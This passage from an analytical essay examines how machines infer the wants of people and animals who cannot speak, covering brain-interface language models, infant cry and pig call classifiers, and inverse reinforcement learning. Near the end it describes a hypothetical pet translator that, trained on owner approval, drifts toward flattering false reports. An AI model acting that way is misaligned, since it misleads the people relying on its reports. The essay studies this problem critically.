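Trying to speak can be tiring for someone with weak muscles. In a 2025 study in *Cell*, Erin Kunz and colleagues tested whether a system could decode words that four people with severe paralysis only imagined saying. Inner speech produced patterns in the motor cortex that were similar to those of attempted speech, but weaker. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the system got between 26% and 54% of the words wrong. More of the sentence depends on the language model when the signals are weaker.

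Even an accurate inner-speech decoder might output a thought the person meant to keep private. When participants counted shapes on a screen, Kunz and colleagues could detect number words that nobody had asked the participants to say to themselves. As safeguards, the researchers trained a decoder for attempted speech to treat inner speech as silence, and let a user unlock an inner-speech decoder by thinking "chitty chitty bang bang", which it recognised more than 98% of the time.

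Other systems suggest whole replies. In 2025, the journalist Antonio Regalado described how Bradford Smith, a man with ALS and a Neuralink implant, uses a chatbot that listens to the conversation and offers him answers. When a friend wanted a gift idea for a girlfriend who loves horses, Smith picked the chatbot's suggestion of a bouquet of carrots.

A user who chooses one of four replies supplies at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, however long the reply is. Each character in the German man's speller could carry up to log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. By this measure, Smith contributed very little to the message about the carrots. But people can mean words they didn't write, as when they choose a birthday card with a verse in it. If the menu includes "I'm thirsty" and the user picks it only when thirsty, the report is faithful even though a machine wrote it. The danger is that a reply may include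 details the user didn't intend. A user who selects "I'm thirsty because nobody came this morning" may have meant only "I'm thirsty".

The risk is greater when the system guesses the message from unreliable answers. Tonin, Birbaumer and Chaudhary (2018), in *A 20-Questions-Based Binary Spelling Interface for Communication Systems*, designed a neural network to work out a completely locked-in patient's whole statement from yes/no answers. They assumed that the near-infrared cap read those answers with 70% accuracy. If the answers were no better than chance, as Spüler found, the network could still have produced a plausible statement, and the family could not have known that it didn't come from the patient.

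### Measuring the model's share

In *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, He, Siok and Wang (2026) write that language models raise the question of "who said what". Several tests can help answer it.

Known-answer questions are a valid test only if the language model can't produce the answer without brain signals. A language model can complete "The capital of France is" on its own, and a chatbot with access to the user's emails may be able to produce his sister's name. It would be safer to show the user an object while the microphone and camera are off, much as testers hide a picture from the helper in a message-passing test.

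Copying tasks should include sentences that are improbable under a language model. A system that gets "I would like some water" right may be relying on the model, but to get "the purple ladder sneezed" right it has to rely mostly on the brain signals. Researchers can also report how many phonemes were right before any language model changed them, as Card and colleagues do. If the phonemes are often wrong but the sentences are highly accurate, much of that accuracy comes from the model.

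Testers can also run the system on noise, as Jo and colleagues did, or swap in recordings from another moment. The swap is the harder test because the recordings are real brain activity. It is better to swap the recordings of two sentences from the same session, since signals drift from day to day and a decoder may fail on another day's recordings for that reason alone. A system that reads the signals should then output the other sentence.

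The user also needs a way to reject a sentence before anyone acts on it. Harrell could use an eye tracker to mark a sentence as wrong or spell out a word the system had missed. The eye tracker was a strong safeguard because it didn't rely on the speech decoder, so an error in one was unlikely to recur in the other.

A completely locked-in person has no such second channel. If the German man had vetoed sentences with his tone, about 13% of his vetoes would have failed, judging by his training results. Asking three times and taking the majority would have reduced this to about 5% if the errors were independent, but they probably weren't, because his control was much better on some days than on others. A few known-answer questions before each session would show whether the veto was working that day.

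Even if a user can reliably veto sentences, accepting one doesn't show that it is what they would have written. Correcting a word may take minutes, so a tired user may accept a sentence that is only roughly right. Researchers could measure how often users let errors pass by occasionally inserting a wrong word, with the user's consent, and counting how often the user objects.

### What help from a language model is worth

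Spelling "My left shoulder hurts" at one character a minute takes 22 minutes. The German man asked for help of this kind. On day 183 he spelled "turn on word recognition", and on day 295 he asked for a way to save whole phrases. Refusing such help to keep his words entirely his own would have overridden his explicit requests.

Other people also shape messages that are spelled slowly. Someone who has to work for every letter will write "come tonight" and leave the listener to work out who should come and why. The researchers added "to continue with the speller" in brackets. A language model that offered several complete versions would let the user choose between them instead.

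Brain interfaces need little help from a language model to convey wants that fit a short list of commands. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces in the field of neurological disease rehabilitation* (2026) describes a person with ALS who controlled a computer with six spoken commands for three months without recalibrating the implant. However, a user can't express wants outside the list this way.

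There is no agreed way to judge these trade-offs. In *Clinical evaluation of communication brain computer interfaces in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, Melby, Asok Kumar and colleagues (2026) found 21 potentially relevant assessments, including typing speed, accuracy and user satisfaction, but none that fully captures what such an interface does for a person with ALS. A system could score well on those three measures even if its language model wrote most of the words.

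A practical solution would be to keep a record of each message that shows which words the brain signals strongly supported, which the model supplied and which the user confirmed. Nobody needs to check the record for a joke, but if a patient seems to refuse a ventilator, the doctor should check it and then ask again in different words, with the model's suggestions switched off.

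## Where the training labels come from in classifiers of infant cries and animal emotion

Casey Harrell could confirm or reject the sentences his speech decoder produced, but a baby can't say whether a cry classifier is right. The classifier's training labels therefore come from someone else, usually a parent who thought, for example, that the baby was hungry. If the parent was wrong, the classifier learns the mistake, and testing won't reveal it because the test labels come from parents too.

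Suppose parents label cries "hungry" or "not hungry" and are right 70% of the time, and a classifier agrees with them on 95% of new cries. Its maker could advertise 95% accuracy, but the classifier would be right about the babies only 65% to 75% of the time. It would be right 75% of the time if every disagreement corrected a parent's mistake, and 65% if every disagreement replaced a right label with a wrong one. If disagreements were equally common among the parents' right and wrong labels, it would be right 68% of the time, counting the correct labels it repeats (0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5%) and the wrong ones it corrects (0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5%).

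A classifier can be more accurate than the people who labelled its training data. If parents' labelling mistakes were random, nothing in the recordings would predict them, and with enough examples the classifier might learn the real differences between cries. But if parents labelled 70% of cries correctly, a classifier that was always right would agree with them only 70% of the time, and a developer comparing scores would discard it for one that agreed 95% of the time. To agree that often, a classifier has to predict most of the parents' mistakes. It could do so if, for example, parents labelled every loud cry as hunger.

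### How developers build a cry classifier

Developers extract the stretches of crying from recordings of babies. Software then measures features of the sound, such as its pitch, its length, how noisy or tonal it is, and its roughness, a rapid flutter in loudness that makes a voice harsh. Many newer systems skip these measurements and give a neural network a spectrogram, a picture of how the sound's energy is spread across frequencies over time. Each recording has a label, such as "hunger" or "pain". The program looks for patterns that go with each label, and the developers test it on recordings they kept out of training.

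Labels for whether a baby is crying are easy to check by listening. For *Infant Cry Detection Using Causal Temporal Representation* (2025), three people listened to each of 457 clips and marked where the crying started and stopped, so that each moment could be labeled by majority vote. Agreement is weaker evidence of why a baby is crying, because three adults who all label a cry as hunger may share the same misconception.

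An app that names the cause of a cry must first detect the cry correctly, which is difficult in an ordinary home. The review *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) describes a detector for day-to-day home recordings with an F1 score of 61.3%, a measure that penalizes both missed cries and false alarms.

### What the public datasets rest on

Lockhart-Bouron, Anikin and colleagues (2023), in *Infant cries convey both stable and dynamic information about age and identity*, criticise the best-known collections of cries. One of them, Baby Chillanto, uses the labels "deaf", "asphyxia", "normal", "hungry" and "pain". The first two are diagnoses, and a baby can fit more than one label, such as "deaf" and "hungry".

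The Donate a Cry dataset has little documentation, and its babies range from newborns to two-year-olds. In one study, a classifier sorted 150 of its cries into five types, including hunger and attention seeking, with 81.27% accuracy. Babies' voices change a lot in two years, so if the older babies had more of the "attention seeking" labels, the classifier could have scored well by recognising age.

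According to the commercial Dunstan Baby collection, "neh" means hungry, "owh" means sleepy and "heh" means discomfort. Nobody had validated these meanings scientifically. Researchers found only 83 usable cries in the collection, about 400 seconds of sound, and their classifier got excellent scores on them. Those scores are less surprising given that each category is defined by a sound, so a program that recognises "neh" is marked correct whether or not the babies making that sound are hungry.

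Many collections of infant cries don't record which baby made each cry, so a classifier that seems to detect hunger may instead be recognising the voice of one baby who supplied most of the hunger cries.

### A recorder in the baby's room

Lockhart-Bouron and colleagues collected better data from 24 healthy babies near Saint-Étienne, France. They put a recorder in each baby's room for 48 hours at a time, at up to four ages between 15 days and 3.5 months, which produced about 3,600 hours of recordings. For each bout of crying, parents wrote down when it began, what they thought the cause was, what they tried and what worked.

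The researchers labelled each bout of crying according to the action that ended it. If the parents thought the baby was hungry but the crying stopped only after a nappy change, the label was "discomfort". They excluded bouts with too much background noise or an unknown cause, and bouts caused by pain, which were too rare to analyse. This left 39,201 separate cries, lasting less than a second on average.

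A classifier trained on ten acoustic features was tested on cries from other recording sessions, so it couldn't succeed by recognising the background noise of a particular day.

| What the classifier had to identify | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the 24 babies was crying | 28% | 4% |
| Which of the four ages the baby was | 40% | 25% |
| Hunger, discomfort or isolation | 36% | 33% |

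Using the parents' opinions as labels gave 35% accuracy. The researchers also considered that each baby might express its needs through its own distinct cries. Telling the classifier which baby was crying raised its accuracy to 43%, but part of this gain may have come from some babies crying more often for one reason. Classifiers trained on a single baby averaged 38% on that baby's other sessions. A few did better, but there was so little data per baby that this could be luck.

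People did no better in two experiments. In one, 146 adults familiarised themselves with a baby's cries by rating them, then tried to name the causes of 30 new cries from the same baby and got 34.8% right. In the other, 102 adults first practised on 69 cries, learning the recorded cause after each answer, and got 35.4% right. Parents were no more accurate than other adults in either experiment.

The researchers knew each baby's identity and age for certain but had to infer why it cried. Wrong labels might therefore have hidden a real difference between the cries, but they can't easily explain a result as low as 36%. If cries clearly revealed their cause and three quarters of the labels were right, a good classifier should have matched about three quarters of the labels. The labels would have to be close to random for it to match only 36%.

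A more plausible objection is that the researchers removed the parts that contained the information. A cry of less than a second has no pauses and hardly any melody, and Lockhart-Bouron and colleagues accept that longer bouts might reveal more. Their participants also listened to somebody else's baby, and for far less time than a parent does.

The study therefore leaves open whether parents can tell why their baby is crying. A parent who knows the last feed was three hours ago has good reason to suspect hunger before hearing the cry. An app in which parents enter the time of the last feed has the same information, and could often be right even without analyzing the cry.

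### When the crying stops

What relieves a baby seems a much better test of a system's report than someone's opinion of the cry. If the report is "I'm hungry" and the baby stops crying when fed, that suggests the report was right but doesn't prove it. A parent who feeds a baby also picks it up, holds it close and gives it something to suck, so a baby that only wanted company may stop crying too.

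Suppose half of a baby's cries are from hunger and half from loneliness. Feeding stops 90% of the hunger cries and, because it involves holding, 80% of the lonely ones. The parents always suspect hunger and offer milk first. Out of 100 cries of each kind, 90 hunger cries and 80 lonely cries will then get the label "hunger". Only 90 of those 170 labels, or 53%, are right.

In this example, the parents' opinion would match the action that stopped the crying in 170 of 200 cases, or 85%, although the opinion was right only half the time. Lockhart-Bouron and colleagues found a match of 75% and took it as a sign that the parents' assessments were fairly valid. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because parents presumably try what they suspect first, which gives that action the first chance to work. The families in their study did not treat every cry as hunger, though, since isolation was the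 most common label.

Crying can also stop by itself because the baby tires or falls asleep, and the parents then credit whatever they tried last. They may also reject a correct explanation because the crying continues. A hungry baby may be too upset to feed at first, and a baby in pain may keep crying even after someone has worked out where it hurts.

Randomising the parents' response would deal with most of this. The system would record its report without showing it to anyone, and the parents would be randomly assigned to feed the baby or to hold it for a minute without feeding it. If the reports are faithful, feeding should have a larger advantage over holding after "hunger" reports than after "loneliness" reports. If the advantage is the same after both, the reports don't help distinguish babies who wanted milk from babies who wanted to be held. Babies who wanted milk would wait an extra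 minute for it in half the cases, which most parents would probably accept.

### Cry classifiers of 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have fixed some of the problems with testing, but the labels have improved less. *LMU-Based Sequential Learning and Posterior Ensemble Fusion for Cross-Domain Infant Cry Classification* (2026) uses two public collections and aims to keep any baby or session in the training set out of the test set. The larger collection has 2,190 recordings that parents provided, with the labels "hungry", "sleepy" and "awake". The label "awake" describes a state that anyone can observe rather than something the baby wants. The smaller collection has 371 recordings and identifies only the sessions, so two sessions with the same baby could still be split between the training and test sets.

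Testing a classifier on babies it wasn't trained on prevents it from scoring better by recognizing familiar voices. But this doesn't correct wrong labels, and if parents tend to make the same mistake, the new babies' recordings will be mislabeled in the same way.

*ChildVox* (2026) tests general AI models that take in sound and answer in words. Each model is given a cry and must label it as hunger, loneliness or discomfort. The instructions define hunger as a "cry pattern associated with feeding need", which presupposes that such a pattern exists. The other definitions closely follow those in the French home study, down to the examples of cold, fever and a full diaper. That study found almost no acoustic difference between the three causes, yet the model has no option to answer that the cry doesn't reveal the cause.

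*Infant Cry Detection In Noisy Environment Using Blueprint Separable Convolutions* (2025) uses cry recordings more cautiously, keeping only two labels, "cry" and "non-cry". The researchers found the public collections extremely limited, so they pooled several, including the French one, into 39.6 hours of sound.

### Cries with a known cause

In a few collections, the label records an event instead of someone's opinion. *Speech transformer models for extracting information from baby cries* (2025) uses two that label cries during a vaccination "pain" and cries during a bath "not pain".

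With labels like these, cries do seem to reveal something about their cause. *Pain cues override identity cues in baby cries* reports that the voice is less stable in pain cries than in discomfort cries, which makes the baby harder to recognise. Lockhart-Bouron and colleagues mention an earlier classifier that distinguished pain from other causes with 71.68% accuracy, and expect pain to be the exception to their own negative result.

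A vaccination differs from a bath in more than pain. The baby is in an unfamiliar room, a stranger is holding its leg, and there is no splashing water. A classifier could learn any of these differences. A better comparison would use cries recorded in the same room with the same handling, with and without the needle, or cries from babies who did and didn't get a numbing cream beforehand. The cream would change the baby's state but almost nothing else, so an accurate classifier's output should change too.

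The cry may also reveal how upset the baby is, whatever the reason. Roughness increases with distress, and pitch rises sharply when distress becomes extreme. Parents can tell pain from mild discomfort by ear, but they do much worse when both cries express the same level of distress. A classifier could therefore report "I'm in pain" for a baby who is furious about a late feed. "I'm extremely upset" would be a weaker claim and would probably be right more often.

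Hospital staff assess newborns' pain by combining several signs, such as facial expression, crying and heart rate. Researchers can check these assessments against procedures done at a known time, such as the heel prick for a blood test. A classifier trained only on the staff's scores would again learn adults' judgements. Training it on the time of the heel prick avoids this, but still assumes that the prick hurt that particular baby. For most babies this assumption is very safe, and much safer than assuming that a crying baby is lonely.

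### Pig calls from birth to slaughter

Researchers who study animal emotion also take labels from events. *Classification of pig calls produced from birth to slaughter* (Briefer, Sypherd and colleagues, 2022) covers 7,414 calls from 411 pigs, which five research groups recorded in 19 kinds of situation. These included nursing, huddling and reunion, but also isolation, fights, castration and the slaughterhouse. A neural network sorted spectrograms of the calls into "positive" and "negative" with 91.5% accuracy and identified the situation with 81.5%.

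The researchers labeled each situation "positive" or "negative" by what they call "intuitive inference", and gave every call from that situation the same label. They justify this with a theory of what emotions are for, in which negative emotions are part of a system that moves an animal away from things that would reduce its chances of surviving and reproducing in nature. A situation counts as negative if it would reduce those chances and pigs avoid it, and as positive if it would improve them and pigs approach or search for it.

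This is a reasonable basis for labels because it refers to what pigs seek and avoid, which is close to what they want, and doesn't depend on how the calls sound to people. Labelling by ear would be worse. *Dark Triad Traits Affect the Perception of Emotions in Animal Calls* had people rate 48 piglet calls from four known situations, including castration and reunion with the sow. The ratings depended on the listener's personality traits, such as narcissism and psychopathy. If such ratings were the labels, the calls a classifier learned to label as contented would depend partly on who had rated them.

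But pigs in the same situation can feel differently. When a piglet's siblings push it off the teat, its squeal still gets the label "positive" because the situation is "nursing". When Briefer and colleagues mapped how the network grouped the calls, they noticed some among calls with the opposite label, and suggest that they may have assumed the wrong emotion for some of them.

A program that always output "negative" would have been right 69% of the time, because 5,129 of the 7,414 calls had that label. The network did much better, at 91.5%, but it may not have learned anything that all negative calls have in common. Each situation had one fixed label, so a network that could identify the situation would also get the label right.

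The network could also have used features of the recording to classify the calls. The researchers divided the calls at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing, so calls from one pig on one day could be in both sets. They also kept the version of the network that scored best on the held-out calls, which tends to make the score slightly too high. Two teams had recorded the "reunion" calls with slightly different procedures, and the network separated these calls into clusters. Briefer and colleagues couldn't tell whether the pigs had called differently or the recordings had different background noise, though a further analysis suggested that noise probably didn't affect the classification.

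A simpler method gives some idea of how much this could matter. It used four measurements, such as the length of the call, and took account of which pig was calling. It correctly classified 85.2% of the calls used to build it but only 61.7% of other calls, where chance was 50.5%. The much richer information in a spectrogram must explain part of the gap between 61.7% and the network's 91.5%, but it is unclear how much.

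Leaving a whole situation out of training would be a harder test. If the network trained on 18 situations and then correctly labelled calls from the nineteenth, recognising a familiar situation couldn't explain its success. One of the five research groups could be left out in the same way. Briefer and colleagues want external validation before farms widely use such a system.

Distinguishing unpleasant from exciting situations is also difficult. Castration is painful and extremely arousing, while huddling is pleasant and calm, so a network might learn to detect arousal instead of unpleasantness. The researchers suspect that one of their measurements, the noisiness of the call, reflects arousal. They trust call length more, because positive calls were also shorter in studies that controlled for arousal. Calls from a pig excited about food would be a good test, because a network that detected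 arousal would label them negative.

Even a correct "negative" label doesn't identify what an animal wants. Isolation and fighting are both negative situations for a pig, but an isolated pig presumably wants company, while a pig in a fight presumably wants to get away from the other pig. Researchers could use weighted doors, as in the mink study, to base the labels on the pigs' own choices instead of on inferences about each situation.

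### What infants look at and reach for

Young infants can look at things and, from about five months, reach for them. A label based on a reach comes from the infant rather than from an adult's opinion about a cry, though an adult still has to decide what the infant was choosing between.

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, showed 6- and 10-month-olds a character trying to climb a hill. A helper pushed it up, and a hinderer pushed it down. Most infants then chose the helper over the hinderer. They also preferred the helper to a neutral character, and the neutral character to the hinderer. The researchers concluded that infants judge individuals by how they treat others.

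*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* proposed a simpler explanation. The climber bounced after reaching the top with the helper, and infants may have liked whichever character they associated with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested bouncing against helping in new versions of the show and argued that the infants' preference depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal.

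Other laboratories had trouble replicating the original result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, followed detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper. ManyBabies, a project in which infant laboratories jointly run the same experiment, then tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories on five continents. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports usable data from 567 of them. In the social version, 49.34% preferred the helper. In a version where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 55.85% preferred the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%.

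The percentages correspond to 187 of 379 infants and 105 of 188. With 379 infants, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so infants could still slightly prefer the helper, but not as strongly as in 2007, at least in this version of the show.

The wider idea that infants prefer helpers has more support than the hill experiment. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, showed infants a scene in which a bear drops its ball and one rabbit returns it while another runs off with it. The infants watched on a screen at home. Their parents were asked to look away, and the experimenter who recorded where they looked couldn't see which rabbit was which, so neither was likely to steer the infants as Hans's questioners had steered him. Of 24 infants, 22 looked longer at the helper, for about 10 seconds compared with 6.6 for the other rabbit.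 But the preference was fragile. When one rabbit changed its behaviour in its last appearance, only 27 of 48 infants looked longer at the more helpful one.

Looking is also harder to interpret than reaching, because people stare at things that puzzle them as well as things they like. Woo and colleagues accept that several processes could produce a look or a reach. They varied the colour of the helper's shirt and the side it stood on to rule out a preference for yellow or the left side, but they can't rule out that infants simply look at whoever was last seen with a happy outcome.

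If a classifier were trained on experiments that measure how long infants look at each character, the label "looked longer at the rabbit that returned the ball" would make the infant's behaviour the ground truth. The label "I like the kind rabbit" would also include the researchers' explanation of that behaviour, and the classifier would then repeat the explanation for every new infant whose eyes moved the same way.

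## What this means for machines that learn preferences

A wrong label in an infant study misleads researchers, but if a machine acts on the label, the mistake affects the infant directly. Preference learning means inferring what someone wants from their behaviour or feedback, so that a machine can act on it. It seems well suited to beings that can't speak, because it can learn from behaviour alone. Its limit is that different wants can lead to the same behaviour, and researchers have worked out quite precisely which wants behaviour can rule out.

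### From behaviour to reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers write a reward function, which assigns points to each action in each situation. A machine then learns by trial and error to collect as many points as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes two uses for this method, letting machines learn skills from an expert and finding out what a natural system is trying to achieve. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) mention foraging bees and singing birds as examples of natural systems.

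Suppose a hen always walks from a wire floor to a floor covered with litter, such as straw or wood shavings. A reward of 1 point for litter and 0 for wire explains this. So does a reward of 0 for everything, because a hen that gains nothing anywhere loses nothing by going to the litter. Ng and Russell showed that constant rewards like this one fit any behaviour, according to *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no single experiment can rule them out. A common remedy is to pick the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward only because the researchers chose that rule, since the hen's behaviour still fits the zero reward equally well.

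Now suppose the hen has to go through a tunnel to reach the litter. One reward function gives her 10 points for reaching the litter. Another gives her 4 points for entering the tunnel and 6 for reaching the litter, and takes the 4 points back if she turns round. Under both, she gets 10 points for the whole trip and a total of zero if she turns back, so they predict the same behaviour, even though she likes the tunnel only under the second.

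*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general rule. If a reward function r fits the behaviour, so does

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

Here s is the situation, a is the action and s′ is the next situation. E is the average over what might happen next, γ discounts later rewards, and Φ can be any function of the situation. In the tunnel example, Φ is −4 in the tunnel and 0 elsewhere, and there is no discounting. More data from the same surroundings can't remove this ambiguity. In an extreme case from *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), the logarithm of how often an animal takes each action is a reward function that fits, so a report based on it would mean only that the hen wants to do what she usually does.

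Testing a hen in new surroundings can help show whether she wants the litter or the tunnel itself. If the researchers wall off the litter end of the tunnel, a hen that only wants litter has no reason to go in, while one that likes the tunnel will go in and stay.

### The hen at the weighted door

So far, we have assumed that the hen is good at getting what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns wants into actions, including habits, mistakes and limited foresight. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

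Suppose a hen in a wire cage pushes open a weighted door and steps into a pen with litter. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for staying in the cage | Reward for reaching the pen | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants litter | 0 | 1 | Chooses the highest reward |
| She wants to leave the cage | −1 | 0 | Chooses the highest reward |
| She wants to stay, but errs | 1 | 0 | Chooses the lowest reward |
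| She wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Pushes the door whatever the rewards are |

A further test can distinguish wanting litter from wanting to leave the cage. If the researchers remove the litter from the pen, a hen that wanted litter should stop pushing, while one that wanted to get out should carry on. But no test can distinguish a hen that wants litter from one that has exactly the opposite wants and always chooses what it wants least, because both will do the same thing whatever the researchers offer.

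Choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists usually do, probably won't identify what the hen wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A programmer can turn the hen that wants litter into the hen that always errs just by reversing the rewards and the planner's rule, so the two programs are about equally long. The program for the hen that wants nothing is one of the shortest, because it only has to state what she does. The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to include how well she judges the door, how far ahead she looks and how much an unfamiliar pen frightens her. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation is longer but don't prove it.

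A wrong guess about what the hen wants could be very bad for her. If a machine assumes nothing about her planner, then for any choice it makes on her behalf, there is a reward function that fits her behaviour and under which that choice is at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

We reject the idea that hens always seek what they least want because of assumptions we already hold. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that observation alone can't supply them. Milder versions of the problem occur in real research. When a lame chicken ignores feed containing a painkiller, the explanation may be its reward (it isn't in pain) or its planner (it hasn't learned what the feed does).

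### What a 73% choice leaves open

Real animals rarely make the same choice every time. Many preference-learning systems allow for this with a formula for noisy choice, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*:

P(a) ∝ exp(β R(a))

P(a) is the probability of choosing option a, and R(a) is its reward. The number β measures how reliably the animal chooses the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at very high β it almost always chooses the best option.

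Suppose a hen chooses litter over wire 73% of the time. Dividing the probability of litter by the probability of wire gives

0.73 / 0.27 = exp(β × [R(litter) − R(wire)])

The natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1, so β times the difference in reward is about 1. The hen may badly want litter but be easily distracted, with a difference of 10 and a β of 0.1. Or it may hardly care but choose very consistently, with a difference of 0.1 and a β of 10. It could even prefer wire but usually choose against that preference, with both numbers at −1. More trials would make the 73% more precise without separating the two factors.

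*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) proves that researchers can recover both factors in certain competitive games, but only if they fix the overall size of the rewards beforehand. If they fix it wrongly, they can still learn which features matter more than others. That may be enough to arrange one hen's pen, but not to decide which of two hens should get the only pen with litter, because that depends on how much each hen wants it.

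Making hens push a weighted door to reach litter helps measure how much they value it. Under the formula, a hen pushes the door half the time when the litter is worth exactly the effort, whatever positive value β has. The door weight at which this happens therefore measures the litter's value in units of effort, much as demand curves do. But two hens that both stop at 0.8 kg may not find that weight equally hard to push.

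### Rewards inferred from mice

Researchers already use these methods on animals. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-UITD*, studied mice that foraged in pairs and got a reward only if both went to the same zone. In each pair, one mouse came to lead and the other to follow. An animal's reward could depend on almost anything, so the researchers allowed it to depend only on the mice's positions and the distance between them. The leaders' inferred rewards depended mainly on their own positions. Followers valued being close to their partner more than leaders did (p = 0.026, five pairs).

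Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that followers are motivated to stay near the leader. But neither mouse could get the reward alone, so a follower that wanted only the reward would also have reason to stay close. As with the hen's tunnel, the follower may value closeness in itself or only as a way to get something else. Letting a follower collect rewards at a place its partner never visits would help to distinguish these possibilities. Zhang and colleagues claim only that their inferred rewards are compatible with the behaviour.

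The method was also tested on simulated games whose true rewards were known. When players could move in any direction, the inferred rewards correlated with the true ones at between 0.34 and 0.83, depending on the game and the role. In a game about collecting gems, the imitating players scored at least as well as the experts they had learned from, even though the correlations were only about 0.65. Good imitation is therefore weak evidence that a machine has correctly inferred what the experts wanted.

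Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared the rewards they inferred from mouse behaviour with an independent measurement. The mice explored an arena without any explicit reward while a sensor recorded dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward signals. The researchers inferred rewards from 159 sequences of behaviour such as grooming and sniffing, and the averages of these rewards correlated with dopamine at around 0.3, which corresponds to about 9% of the variation. The spread of the inferred rewards also resembled that of the dopamine signal, but this is less surprising because the researchers had chosen a skewed distribution, since dopamine signals are skewed.

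Comparing inferred rewards with something other than behaviour, such as dopamine, is the right kind of check, because many other reward functions would fit the behaviour equally well. Dopamine is not a record of what a mouse wants either, so the check has limits.

*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) allows a mouse's rewards to change over time. This is realistic, because a mouse that has just drunk wants less water. But it also makes wrong explanations harder to rule out, since almost any change in behaviour can then be explained as a change in what the mouse wants.

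### Narrowing down the explanations

Shared biology can supply some of the assumptions that behaviour can't. Hens that always chose what was worst for them would have starved or been killed by predators, so we have good reason to reject that planner. The argument works well for food, water and injury, but it is weaker for things hens' ancestors never met, such as wire cages, and for wants that don't help an animal survive. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that human goals certainly differ from what evolution selected for.

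Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest another assumption, resource rationality, which holds that people make sensible use of limited time and mental capacity. This would explain many apparent mistakes. For example, a hen that doesn't push an unfamiliar door may want litter but have had no chance to learn where the door leads. Armstrong and Mindermann considered a similar idea and thought it extremely difficult to apply.

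Some assumptions come too close to presupposing the answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) proposes choosing the reward function that scores the observed behaviour furthest above a baseline known to be much worse. If researchers used "stays in the cage" as the hen's baseline, they would be assuming that she is better off outside.

Once biology has ruled out absurd models of how an animal acts on its preferences, researchers can learn much more from well-chosen tests. A hen that ignores the litter door may not want litter, or she may be unable to work the door. To find out which, researchers could first train her to open it for food. If she then pushes against 1 kg to reach food but doesn't push at all to reach litter, weakness and not knowing how the door works are poor explanations.

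A machine also doesn't always need to know which explanation is right. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) keep every reward function that fits the evidence and choose the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Suppose a farmer can't tell whether a hen wants litter or wants to leave her cage. Moving her to a pen with litter works in both cases. If the only options are to put litter in the cage or to move her to a bare pen, either could fail completely, so the farmer needs another test. The method calculates the worst possible loss, so the farmer can see whether the evidence is good enough for the decision.

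This kind of caution still depends on the normative assumptions. Unless they rule out the possibility that the hen wants the opposite of what she chooses, anything that might help her might also be the worst thing for her.

### What speech normally adds

When a person's behaviour is ambiguous, we can usually ask. If we think someone opened a window because they were hot, they can tell us that they actually smelled gas and want the window left open. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem still applies to speech, because a listener has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. People's answers about their own values can also depend on the order of the questions. But people can tell us their reasons, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that without someone's reasons we are unlikely to predict what they would choose among new options.

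Correction is the easiest of the three to replace. A horse can touch a "blanket off" symbol, and an infant can push a spoon away. A machine can learn from such responses if it acts in small steps and lets the being undo them.

Animals can't explain their choices, so explanations have to come from experiments that change one thing at a time. Removing the litter from the pen, for example, partly shows why the hen pushes the door. Endorsement is harder to establish. An animal that makes the same choice after weeks of experience with both options comes close to endorsing it, but a dog can't tell us that it wishes it cared less about treats. A paralysed person with a reliable brain interface can both explain and endorse their choices, so a machine that acts for them should ask about their reasons and whether they endorse what they want.

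### When owners or carers supply the approval

Chatbot developers often show people two answers, ask which is better, and train the chatbot to produce the kind people prefer. A company could train a pet translator the same way, using owners' ratings.

Suppose a cat wants affection 20% of the time and food or an open door the other 80%. Owners approve of the translation "I love you" 90% of the time, whatever the cat wants. They approve of a correct translation about food or the door only 70% of the time, perhaps because they then have to do something.

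| What the translator does | Owners' approval | Correct reports |
|---|---|---|
| Always reports the cat's want correctly | 74% | 100% |
| Replaces half of the other messages with "I love you" | 82% | 60% |
| Always outputs "I love you" | 90% | 20% |

Training for approval moves the translator down this table. The developer sees the ratings rise while the translator's reports get worse. A classifier trained on parents' labels copies the parents' mistakes, but training for approval goes further by favouring whichever mistakes please people most.

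More ratings wouldn't solve this. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes the log-odds that someone prefers option i to option j as

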